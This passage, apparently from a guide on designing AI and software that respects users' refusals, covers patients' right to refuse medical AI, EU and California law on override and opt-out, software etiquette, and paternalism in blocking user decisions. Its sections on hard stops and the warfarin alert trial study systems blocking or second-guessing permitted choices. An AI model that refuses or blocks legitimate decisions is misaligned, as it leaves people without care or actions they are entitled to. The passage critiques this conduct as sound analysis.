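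A person can delete a companion app herself, but a patient doesn't control the software her hospital uses. In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons included bias in AI systems, the difficulty of explaining their results, and the doctor's role in helping patients work out what they value. Their most distinctive argument concerned the future of society. As Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, reconstructs it, it runs roughly as follows:

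1. People have a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A concern is rational if the person can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and if the explanation fits the scientific evidence and what informed people could reasonably judge.
2. Some concerns about medical AI meet this standard. For example, AI might outmatch doctors, a few companies might monopolise diagnosis, or AI systems might come to control key institutions.
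3. A hospital that uses AI on a patient without letting her refuse prevents her from acting on those concerns.
4. Patients therefore have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning.

The weak version of a patient's right to refuse AI in diagnosis covers only diagnoses made entirely by AI. The strong version also covers diagnoses made by a doctor who uses AI for advice, which is how hospitals use most of these systems. A patient can exercise the strong version only if someone tells her that AI is involved.

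Hatherley objects that the first premise would also imply a right to opt out of managed care, in which insurers control which treatment patients receive in order to limit costs. Many people have rational concerns about managed care, but patients have no general right to opt out of it. A hospital can leave AI out of one patient's diagnosis more easily than it can change how it gets paid. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but the right to refuse AI then depends largely on how easily the hospital can accommodate a refusal. The premise also requires someone to decide whether a patient's concern is rational. If a hospital made her defend her view of society before it honoured her refusal, it would be penalising her for refusing.

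One objection to letting patients refuse AI is that hospitals would have to pay to maintain two systems. The cost depends on what patients refuse. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a year, 2% of patients refuse AI, and a doctor needs ten extra minutes to read a scan without it. That adds about 33 hours of work a year. If those 200 patients also refuse scanners that use machine learning to produce the image, the hospital might need a second scanner for them. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, restate the right they proposed earlier in a way that avoids the largest of these costs. Patients can insist that doctors make the diagnosis, but not that the hospital remove AI from all its equipment.

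Refusal may also lead to worse care. In their later paper, Ploug and Holm accept that a patient who refuses AI gives up its benefits and does nothing to correct its errors. They expect patients to face more pressure to accept AI as the systems improve. They therefore also propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from an independent AI system. This would help a patient who fears a mistake, but not one who objects to any use of AI in medicine.

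Adults can generally refuse treatment that would help them, which weakens the objection that patients who decline AI may get worse care. Many respondents to a survey described in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* thought patients should be free to reject AI even if that was unwise. The harder problem is that care without AI may disappear. One respondent asked what would happen if doctors lost the ability to read scans themselves, and another thought that a right to refuse needs an "equally available option". *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* sets a slightly lower standard, a clinically reasonable alternative. This is more realistic, because an equal alternative may be impossible once AI outperforms doctors.

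Hatherley also cites the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who compares AI advice to a doctor's other sources, such as journals and half-remembered lectures. Patients can't forbid a doctor to remember a lecture, but unlike a lecture, an AI system run by an outside company may receive their medical records. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing AI with a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes a meaningful part in their care, even when a senior surgeon remains responsible.

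Their paper also separates two requests that can sound the same. A patient may want to keep AI away from her data or her diagnosis, or she may want the hospital to provide a different service with its own staff and equipment. Temsah and colleagues think the first request has a stronger claim. They recommend that doctors ask what the patient objects to, explain which uses they can avoid and what she might lose, and write down what they agree. Their advice can be turned into a set of options like these:

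| What worries the patient | What the clinic could offer | What she might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Her records go to an outside company | Keep them out of that company's tool | Automatic summaries and some speed |
| The doctor may follow the AI without thinking | Have the doctor reach a view before seeing the AI's | A few minutes of the appointment |
| The system may work badly for people like her | Show her its results for similar patients, or have a doctor read the scan | Any extra accuracy the system would have given |
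| She wants no part in medical AI | Have doctors make the diagnosis | The AI's benefits, though some equipment may still use it |

Temsah and colleagues add that refusal should not lead to coercion, disadvantage or a reduction in otherwise appropriate care. Refusing can still mean an unavoidably longer wait if a doctor needs more time to read the scan, but moving the patient to the back of the queue because she refused would be a penalty.

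A narrow right to refuse therefore has better support than the broad political one. It covers uses of AI that a clinic can leave out safely and at reasonable cost, and it doesn't require patients to prove their concerns are rational. It won't satisfy people who want to resist medical AI as a whole, and they may have to do that through politics.

### What the law requires

European law gives the people who supervise an AI system the clearest right to a stop control, and often does not extend that right to the people the system affects. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and many medical devices. To protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of everyone affected, makers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop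 button or similar procedure. In a hospital, the doctor would be able to override the system, but Article 14 does not give the patient any such control. An assistant that books flights would normally fall outside Article 14.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Designers should check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

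Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when software rejects a loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

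The word "solely" excludes many uses of AI in medicine, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Patients still have no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions under EU or Council of Europe rules, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*. In the UK, *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds that patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but that it is less clear whether they can stop AI from analysing their tissue samples. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports that Ploug and other researchers have called for patients to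 have the right to receive an explanation, to give or withdraw consent and to get a second opinion.

California's rules on automated decisions come closer to letting people decline AI altogether. Before a business uses automated technology to make a significant decision, such as one about jobs, housing, education, loans or healthcare, it must tell people and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision, and there are further exceptions for some decisions about hiring, work and school admissions. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

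These rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, so they may not cover a decision by a manager who properly reviews an AI recommendation. They also cover only businesses subject to California's consumer privacy law, which exempts much of the medical information that other privacy laws protect. Hospital patients may therefore get less protection than the rules' mention of healthcare suggests.

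Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. California's privacy regulations require that the more private choice be no slower or harder to make than the less private one. Neither rule covers every AI feature, since a company may rely on a legal ground other than consent or the feature may use no personal data. Even so, a sensible test for an off switch is whether turning the feature off takes no more steps than turning it on.

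The law is less developed on chatbots that manipulate people who try to say goodbye. Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping someone talking for another minute probably doesn't meet that threshold, though months of pressure on a vulnerable person might. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative and addictive design, and it scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026 in its work programme. The proposal would create no duties until the EU's Parliament and Council had adopted it and it had started to apply.

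In the past two years, lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety. Karpas reports that most of these bills focus on disclosure, for example by requiring regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that almost all users already know this. The reminders also don't prevent a chatbot from hinting that it has one more thing to tell when a user tries to leave. A rule against withholding information to delay someone who has said goodbye would address that tactic more directly.

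## How rules of politeness help or hinder the user

A companion app can use friendly words to delay someone who has said goodbye, so a pleasant tone is poor evidence that software will accept a refusal. A system's etiquette is the set of rules its designers choose for how it interrupts, addresses and makes requests of its user. These rules can make refusing easier, but bad ones hide the choice among greetings and apologies.

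### Why people judge software by its manners

When software decides what a person needs to know and when, it takes on a role that until recently only people had. Christopher Miller, who worked on computer assistants for military pilots at the engineering company Honeywell, argued in *Rules of Etiquette* (2000) that such software should therefore follow the rules people expect of each other. *Social Computing*, a chapter on politeness in software, repeats an example from his later writing. Someone who hits their thumb with a hammer blames themselves, but they may blame a computer for an error they started. The chapter adds that this reaction isn't foolish if the program acts for a company. When an installation program interrupts a user, for example, people at the company decided when it would do so.

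Several of Miller's ten rules concern refusal. Software should make its errors very easy to override, get out of the way when the user tells it it is wrong, and never make the same mistake twice. He drew partly on the Pilot's Associate, a project by Lockheed and the US Air Force. Its designers reduced their own rules to two: the pilot is always in charge, and controlling the assistant must take less effort than the assistant saves.

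A useful test for each step of a task is whether answering the assistant's questions takes much less time than doing the step by hand. If rebooking a trip to Denver by hand takes a user 20 minutes, she can easily spare 10 seconds to answer a question about it. But if she can move a calendar entry herself in 20 seconds, two such questions use up all the time the assistant would have saved her.

Whitworth (2005), in *Polite computing*, defined politeness as offering control of a social interaction to the other party. He derived four rules from this, which would apply to the woman's assistant as follows:

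- **Respect the user's choice:** if she keeps her Thursday flight, the assistant leaves it alone.
- **Disclose yourself:** a message shows which program sent it and on whose behalf.
- **Offer useful choices:** she sees the flights she might want, not all 40.
- **Remember past choices:** the assistant doesn't offer the 6 a.m. flight again after she has turned it down.

None of the four rules is about tone. Whitworth's example of impolite software is a pop-up window, which takes over the screen before the user has chosen anything, and adding "please" wouldn't change that. Handing the user every decision would take his definition too literally, because the word "useful" in the third rule limits it. Miller warned that etiquette rules don't always have to be followed and that breaking one deliberately can sometimes help.

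### How Clippy treated a refusal

Clippy was an animated paper clip that Microsoft added to its Office programs in the late 1990s. When someone typed "Dear", it offered to help with the letter. Microsoft asked Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor, for evidence that Clippy could be improved. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass recalls that Clippy made this offer no matter how many times the user had rejected it.

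By Whitworth's rules, Clippy was cheerful but impolite, because it neither respected nor remembered the user's choice. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, from the computing historians' group SIGCIS, cites a Microsoft engineer's explanation that the feature was optimised for first-time use. A new user might welcome the first offer of help with a letter, but by the tenth offer the program has ignored nine refusals.

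Nass then made Clippy popular without fixing this or making any other fundamental change to the software. His version asked whether its advice had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", it said it was angry, opened an email complaining to Microsoft and urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed it to 25 people, and nearly all praised it. Their praise shows that designers can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether a system respects refusals, though reactions to a demonstration don't show how people would have felt after another month of unwanted offers.

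Clippy would have needed only one stored setting to record that a user had declined help with letters. Nass believed that fixing Clippy's behavior would have taken advanced artificial intelligence, and that may be true of learning when a person wants help.

SIGCIS contrasts Clippy with the red line that a word processor draws under a misspelt word. The line is easy to notice, but the writer can deal with it whenever she likes or ignore it. An assistant can often present information in the same way. For example, it can leave the note "Two Friday flights available" beside a trip in the user's calendar until she looks.

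### Good timing and unreliable advice

Etiquette can affect both how people feel and how well they work. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, tested 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. Participants flew with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the engines, warned of possible faults and advised which readings to check.

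The program's advice was correct for either 8 or 6 out of 10 faults. It also had either good or poor etiquette, which in this experiment meant timing and patience:

| | Good etiquette | Poor etiquette |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving advice | Five-second warning | No warning |
| If the participant was already checking the engines | No message | A message anyway |
| Next instruction | After the participant finished the current check | Before the participant finished |

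Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the advice was more reliable, and also when the program was polite. They did almost as well with the polite but less reliable program as with the rude but more reliable one. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern. The difference between those two conditions was not statistically significant, but 16 people are too few to show that the conditions were equal, and Parasuraman and Miller call their results preliminary.

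Parasuraman and Miller also tested whether any interruption would have done the same harm by giving four more people general reminders, such as not to forget the engines. The timing of these reminders made no significant difference, so the researchers concluded that the harm came from nagging people about a task they were already doing. That is plausible, but a test with four people could easily have missed an effect.

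People make better use of the same advice when they can finish one step before hearing about the next. The woman's assistant should therefore wait to ask about the hotel until she has chosen a flight.

People trusted the polite program more although its advice was no better, and such misplaced trust can lead users to miss errors. Suppose a polite assistant gets 40 of 100 bookings wrong and a rude one gets 20 wrong. If politeness leads a user to trust them equally, she may check half the bookings from each. Even if she spots every error in the bookings she checks, she will miss about 20 errors from the polite assistant and about 10 from the rude one.

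Parasuraman and Miller reported that people performed best when a program was both reliable and polite, in answer to the worry that it might need only "a nice face". That is a good reason to build both qualities into a product, but it doesn't protect a user whose assistant is polite and unreliable. She needs evidence of how accurate it is, such as a count of the bookings she has had to correct.

An interface that keeps quiet can also mislead people. Parasuraman and Miller describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite positioning signal when an antenna cable frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position and no longer corrected for wind and tide. The display didn't make this obvious, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket. Investigators blamed the crew's overreliance on the equipment and inadequate training. Parasuraman and Miller add that the crew would have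 expected a human colleague to report the lost signal, and so took silence to mean that all was well.

If the woman's assistant loses access to her email, it should tell her even if she is busy. Otherwise she may assume that the client hasn't written and miss her chance to stop or change the trip. But frequent false alarms can make people stop using a warning system, as pilots did with early collision warnings in airliners.

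### Does polite wording make people more careful?

Parasuraman and Miller's experiment suggests that politeness could make people accept bad advice. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found the opposite when they changed only a chatbot's wording. Students answered 30 hard multiple-choice questions, each with four options, after seeing a simulated chatbot's reply to each one. Nine of the replies were hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. The replies contained polite phrases such as "with respect" for 52 students and were neutral for 68.

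| | Polite chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False answers accepted | 20% | 25% |
| Correct answers accepted | 62% | 64% |
| Quiz score | 69% | 68% |
| Average rating of mental demand | 4.71 | 3.75 |

The effect is small, with students who used the polite chatbot accepting on average about half an answer fewer, out of nine false ones, than the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the chatbot. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, so the researchers think its wording may have made them pay closer attention. They acknowledge that this could be a novelty effect that would fade as people got used to the phrases.

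The polite replies may also have differed in more than politeness, since the researchers made them by having commercial chatbots rewrite the neutral ones. In their published example, a false reply about the architect of Hearst Castle, only the polite version ends by suggesting further inquiry. That suggestion gives readers a reason to doubt the reply, however politely it is worded.

Earlier findings also conflict. Pak and colleagues report that attempts to repeat the 2004 result have had mixed success. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which less polite automation improved people's performance when the system recommended an action rather than only assessing the situation. So designers can't count on courtesy to make people more trusting or more careful. The interface should mark uncertain answers and show their sources.

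### Apologising for an interruption

Polite wording might make an unwanted interruption easier to bear. Wilkie, Jack and Littlewood (2005), in *System-initiated digressive proposals in automated human–computer telephone dialogues*, tested this with 111 people who phoned an automated banking service to check a balance. On the third call, the service interrupted most of them with one of three wordings of an offer for a savings account with better interest. The rest heard no offer. Participants rated the service's usability on a seven-point scale before and after that call.

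| Opening words | Length | Usability before and after | Callers who got their balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know you won't mind me cutting in" | 30 seconds | 5.56, then 4.94 | 90% |
| "I'm very sorry to interrupt" | 31 seconds | 5.79, then 5.10 | 100% |
| "I'm interrupting to inform you" | 18 seconds | 5.72, then 4.83 | 76% |
| No offer | – | 5.71, then 5.72 | 96% |

The interruption lowered the ratings with all three wordings, and the differences between them were not significant. The apology did not measurably change how usable people found the service.

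In interviews at the end, 54% preferred the blunt version, mainly because it was short and to the point. The apologetic one came second with 29%. Only 11% chose "I know you won't mind", which many people found presumptuous. That wording also states the caller's agreement before she has a chance to object.

Afterwards, the callers who had heard no offer listened to recordings of all three. Half preferred the apology and 38% the blunt version. A design team choosing between phrases in a meeting is in much the same position as these listeners, so it should test the phrases on people who are busy with a task.

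The blunt version had its own serious problem. After the offer, it asked, "Would you like another service?" Callers had to answer "yes" to get their balance, although they hadn't yet received any service. Seven of the 29 people in the blunt group answered "no" and lost the call. Someone who has just turned down a savings account could easily mistake the question for another sales offer. The service should have returned callers to the menu they had been about to hear, so that an answer about the offer couldn't end the call.

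The experiment was a hard test of politeness because the offer was long and unrelated to the caller's task. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a short, low-key message beginning "You might like to know" did not change people's ratings of the service. Shortening an interruption may therefore help more than apologising for it.

### Why a phrase suits one request and grates in another

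The wordings in the banking study came from a theory of human conversation. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, hold that people want to act without interference and to have others' approval. An interruption threatens both wants, because it takes a person's attention and suggests that the speaker doesn't care what that person is doing. Miller and Ott, in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling*, point out that almost any interaction threatens these wants to some degree, since the listener has to attend to it.

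In Brown and Levinson's theory, the seriousness of the threat depends on the listener's power over the speaker, the social distance between them, and the size of the imposition. Elaborate politeness suits a serious imposition, but speakers can be blunt when it is small or the matter is urgent, as with "watch out!"

Suppose a designer gives the woman's assistant one opening for everything it writes: "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but I was wondering whether..."

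| Message | Listener's power | Distance | Imposition | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks her client to delay the meeting by a week | High, since he pays her | Fairly large | Large | Suits the request |
| Asks her sister what time dinner is | Equal | Small | Small | Sounds cold or sarcastic |
| Asks the woman whether she wants an aisle seat | High, since she can switch the assistant off | Small after months of use | Tiny | Wastes her time |
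| Tells the woman that a stranger is using her card | High | Small | Small compared with the danger | Delays the warning |

Too much politeness can also be confusing. Wilkie and colleagues note that when a speaker is unexpectedly polite, listeners look for a reason. The sister might wonder whether the woman is annoyed with her.

It is debatable how far the theory applies to messages from software to its user. Wilkie and colleagues cite McFarlane, who considered politeness irrelevant to interface design because computers have no feelings to protect and people don't seek their approval. He recommended the blunt style throughout. The banking study partly supports him, but the complaints about "I know you won't mind" suggest that people notice presumptuous wording in software.

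Power and distance are also loosely defined. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, accepts that they affect how people use language but argues that researchers need to define both terms more carefully. A designer can use these factors to compare two requests but shouldn't have software calculate a politeness score from them.

### Repairing an assistant that always greets, apologises and asks

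Suppose the client has confirmed the new date and the woman texts her assistant, "Move my Denver trip to Friday." Its designers have told it to greet her, apologise for interrupting and ask permission before every step. Its first message is:

> Good afternoon! I'm so sorry to disturb you. Is now a good time for a quick question about your trip?

If she agrees, it asks whether she would mind if it searched for flights. It repeats this routine for each of the six steps and finishes by asking whether she needs anything else. Counting one message and her reply as an exchange, the task looks like this:

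| Step | Exchanges under the fixed rules | Exchanges after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Search for Friday flights | 2 | 0 |
| Choose a flight, change the ticket and change the hotel | 6 | 1 |
| Move the meeting in her own calendar | 2 | 0, with an entry in the log |
| Tell the client that she will be there on Friday | 2 | 1 |
| Ask whether she needs anything else | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **2** |

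The fixed rules add 11 exchanges. The AI asks six times whether it is a good time, asks twice about harmless steps, adds two exchanges by splitting one decision into three, and asks one closing question. Deleting the greetings and apologies would shorten the messages but leave all 13 exchanges. At 10 seconds each, the exchanges take 130 seconds, while two fuller prompts at 30 seconds each take 60.

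By the time the assistant asks about the ticket, the expensive step, the user has already answered five questions, so approval fatigue may have set in. The polite phrasing also makes her answer ambiguous. If the assistant asks "Would you mind if I changed your ticket?", a reply of "no" literally gives permission, so someone who hurriedly types it to refuse could end up with a new flight.

"Is now a good time?" causes a different problem. If she replies "not now", she may not know that the fare expires in an hour. The repaired assistant gives her the facts at once:

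> **Move your Denver trip to Friday for $212 more?**
>
> **Flight:** Choose 6:00 a.m. or 12:05 p.m. Both cost the same and are non-refundable. The fare expires at 6 p.m. today.
>
> **Hotel:** Arrive on Friday instead of Thursday. Same price per night.
>
> [Keep Thursday] [Change flight only] [Change flight and hotel]

She can see how long she has to decide. After she changes the flight, a second prompt shows her the message to the client, which she can edit or choose not to send.

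The designers also need to replace the three fixed rules with conditions. The assistant should interrupt her only when it can't continue without her or when waiting would leave her worse off. It should begin with the decision she has to make. After a refusal, it should ask again only if a relevant fact has changed, and name that fact. A new question is justified if she keeps the Thursday flight and the airline then cancels it, but not if the Friday fare drops by $5. Asking again only because the assistant thinks she chose badly would raise the problem of paternalism.

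Miller's work on a later assistant for helicopter pilots offers one way to handle conflicting rules. His team had pilots and engineers rate the importance of different behaviours, and the software used these ratings to decide when and how to change the display. He reports that users seemed to accept the software well even when it made mistakes. Designers could also tune the ratings to each person's preferences, much as LookOut's users could set how readily it interrupted them.

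The controls for refusing should always be in the same place and do the same thing, so that people know what will happen when they refuse. Tone can be a matter of taste. Some of the bank's callers liked the apology, and the woman may enjoy a "good afternoon" once a day. But changing the assistant's tone should never change which actions need her permission or how long it remembers a refusal.

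## How far a system should push back against a user's decision

If an assistant asks a user a third time to confirm a purchase because it considers the purchase unwise, it is trying to change her mind. She may welcome that if, for example, she has misread the date on a ticket, but sometimes she knows what she is doing and wants the assistant to proceed. A designer has to decide how hard the system may push and what justifies pushing harder.

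### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism means checking whether a choice is informed and voluntary, and interfering only if that is in doubt. Hard paternalism means overriding a choice even when it is both. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill argued that if there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, others may warn him but not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children and for people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

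When the woman with the Denver trip picks a non-refundable fare, the assistant is using soft paternalism if it tells her the fare is non-refundable, and hard paternalism if it declines to book it because she might regret it. A designer can tell them apart by asking what she could say to make the assistant go ahead. The check is soft if "I know, book it" is enough, and hard if no answer would be.

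Soft paternalism turns into hard paternalism when a designer treats an unwise choice as proof that the person hasn't understood it. Every choice the system classes as unwise would then fail the check for understanding. Evidence of a misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as a wrong date in the person's message or a fee they haven't seen.

Neither kind covers harm to other people. An assistant that declines to send an abusive email is protecting the recipient, so it needs a different justification from one that protects users from themselves.

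### Five responses in order of force

When a user overrides its advice, a system can respond in five ways, from informing her once to blocking her. The table lists what would justify each one.

| Response | In the flight example | Who bears the harm | Can it be undone? | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform once | "This fare is non-refundable." | Anyone | Yes or no | One relevant fact that she may not have |
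| Ask to confirm | "Book it anyway?" | Mainly her | Only at a cost | That a slip or misunderstanding is plausible |
| Delay | Book in 10 minutes unless she cancels | Her or others | No, but waiting costs little | That she seems rushed, or that she asked for the delay beforehand |
| Demand a reason | She types why before it books | Others, or someone in her care | No | That most such overrides are mistakes, and that someone will read the reasons |
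| Block | It won't book | Others who haven't agreed to the risk | No | That it is nearly always right when they disagree |

Informing the user and asking her to confirm are forms of soft paternalism. A delay is also soft if it gives her time to think and she can still go ahead afterwards. Requiring a reason is soft if the system accepts any reason, but hard if it decides whether her reason is good enough. Blocking a decision that would harm only the user is hard paternalism.

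How much a response burdens the user can change with the circumstances. A 10-minute delay does no harm if the fare the user wants lasts until 6 p.m., but it is as bad as a block if the fare expires in five minutes. Typing a reason takes a few seconds, and a tired user may type "ok". Designers should therefore rank the responses by how much each would burden the user in that case.

How much a block restricts a user also depends on her alternatives. If the assistant declines to book a flight, she can book it on the airline's website. If hospital software blocks a prescription and the doctor has no other way to order the drug, the patient goes without it. A hard stop, which the user can't override at the moment of decision, needs the strongest justification when it removes the only option. EU law will require that the people who oversee high-risk systems have a way to override them.

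A system's higher overall accuracy is weaker support for letting it block a user's decision than it seems, because the relevant measure is how often the system is right when the two disagree. Suppose the system picks the better of two options 95% of the time, the user does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the system is right in 19% of cases, and only the user is right in 4%. The system is therefore wrong in 4 of every 23 disagreements, or about 17%, although its overall error rate is 5%. Its error rate in disagreements will be higher still if the user tends to override it when she has information the system lacks.

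Let r be the share of overrides that are right, H the loss when a wrong override goes ahead, and D the loss when the system blocks a right one. A block lowers the expected loss only if:

(1 − r) × H > r × D

When r is 17%, the block makes things worse once stopping a right decision does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as allowing a wrong one. This calculation suits questions with a correct answer, such as a drug dose, but not the woman's decision to keep Friday free for her sister, because the system has no better answer to offer.

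### A drug alert that almost blocked the order

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert near the top of this order. It was designed for patients who might be given both the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the prescription unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

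The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to this alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a success when the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received a drug late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the patients came to harm.

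If the hard-stop group had responded like the other group, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore led them to drop about 85 more orders, and one patient waited for a needed drug for every 21 of these. Dropping some of the 85 may have prevented bleeding, so the delays don't show that the alert did more harm than good. The main measure can't settle this because it records whether clinicians obeyed the alert, not whether the alert was right. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs, which was sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV.

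The danger to these four patients came from inaction, which is also what can make a block look like the cautious option. The review board had first rejected the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

When a block is necessary, designers can reduce this danger by having the software let known exceptions through, connect the user at once to a person who can lift the block, and raise an alarm if a blocked order leaves a patient without any treatment. After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's call, which lets a clinician explain the case to someone who can assess it.

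### Why clinicians override most alerts

Ordinary drug alerts have the opposite problem. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a smaller meta-analysis of 16 articles, estimated the rate at 90%.

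These rates don't show how often the clinicians were wrong. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists innocent explanations for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision.

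The reasons users give for overriding a warning may not separate good overrides from careless ones. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some of these doctors may have prescribed the drug but still acted on the warning, in which case the alert worked. Others may have picked the first plausible reason on the list. The recorded reason doesn't distinguish these cases unless someone checks whether the monitoring took place.

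Doctors seem more willing to heed a warning specific to the patient than an ordinary one. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, alerts used patients' genetic results to flag painkillers that their bodies might break down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts (63%), but only 40% when the patient had taken such drugs before, perhaps because they already knew how the patient had coped. The study had no comparison group of ordinary alerts, so the genetic detail may not explain the whole difference.

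If users ignore a warning that is often wrong, replacing it with a block will do more damage, because the block will be wrong just as often. Suppose an assistant warns a user about every non-refundable fare, and she books nine in ten of them anyway. It should warn her only when something makes the fare riskier than usual, such as a client who hasn't confirmed the date.

### Letting people adjust the system's answer

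Some overrides are all-or-nothing only because the interface offers nothing in between. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well students had done on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions and could use a statistical model instead of their own judgement. They were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants who chose the model had to accept its predictions unchanged, while others could adjust each one slightly.

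Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the idea with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. In both studies, far more people chose the model when they could adjust it:

| Task | Chose the model when they couldn't adjust it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
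| Test scores, online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |
| Bike rentals, online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bikes) |

People who could adjust a prediction by two percentiles were about as willing to use the model as those who could adjust it by ten. Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants how their model worked, but this did not significantly affect whether people chose it (64%, compared with 60%).

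People who can adjust a system's answers may make good ones worse, and Dietvorst and colleagues concede that their participants often did. They argue that this loss is worth accepting because people who can't adjust a model tend to abandon it and do worse still. In the bike study, the average error was 128 bikes for people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all, 110 for those allowed small adjustments and 100 for those who could change the prediction freely. The model alone was off by about 80, so adjusting it was better than rejecting it but worse than following it.

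Two other studies strengthen the objection. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), an experiment with 292 people, found that participants were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm over another person if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and overall accuracy fell. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm and 10% performed better.

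Taking the override away from all the judges would penalize those who use it well. A gentler response is to show each person their own record. The woman's assistant could tell her, "You've waited for a lower fare 12 times. The fare fell 3 times." She can then decide how much to trust her hunches, and she is still free to follow them.

These experiments all concern predictions that someone can later mark right or wrong. They give no reason to limit how far a user can change her hotel budget, which is hers to set. If people are content to adjust a prediction by only two percentiles, a company could exploit this by adding a slider that changes almost nothing and advertising it as control. Participants in the first two experiments could also reject the model entirely, and an interface with a limited slider should let users do the same.

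### When a system gives way too easily

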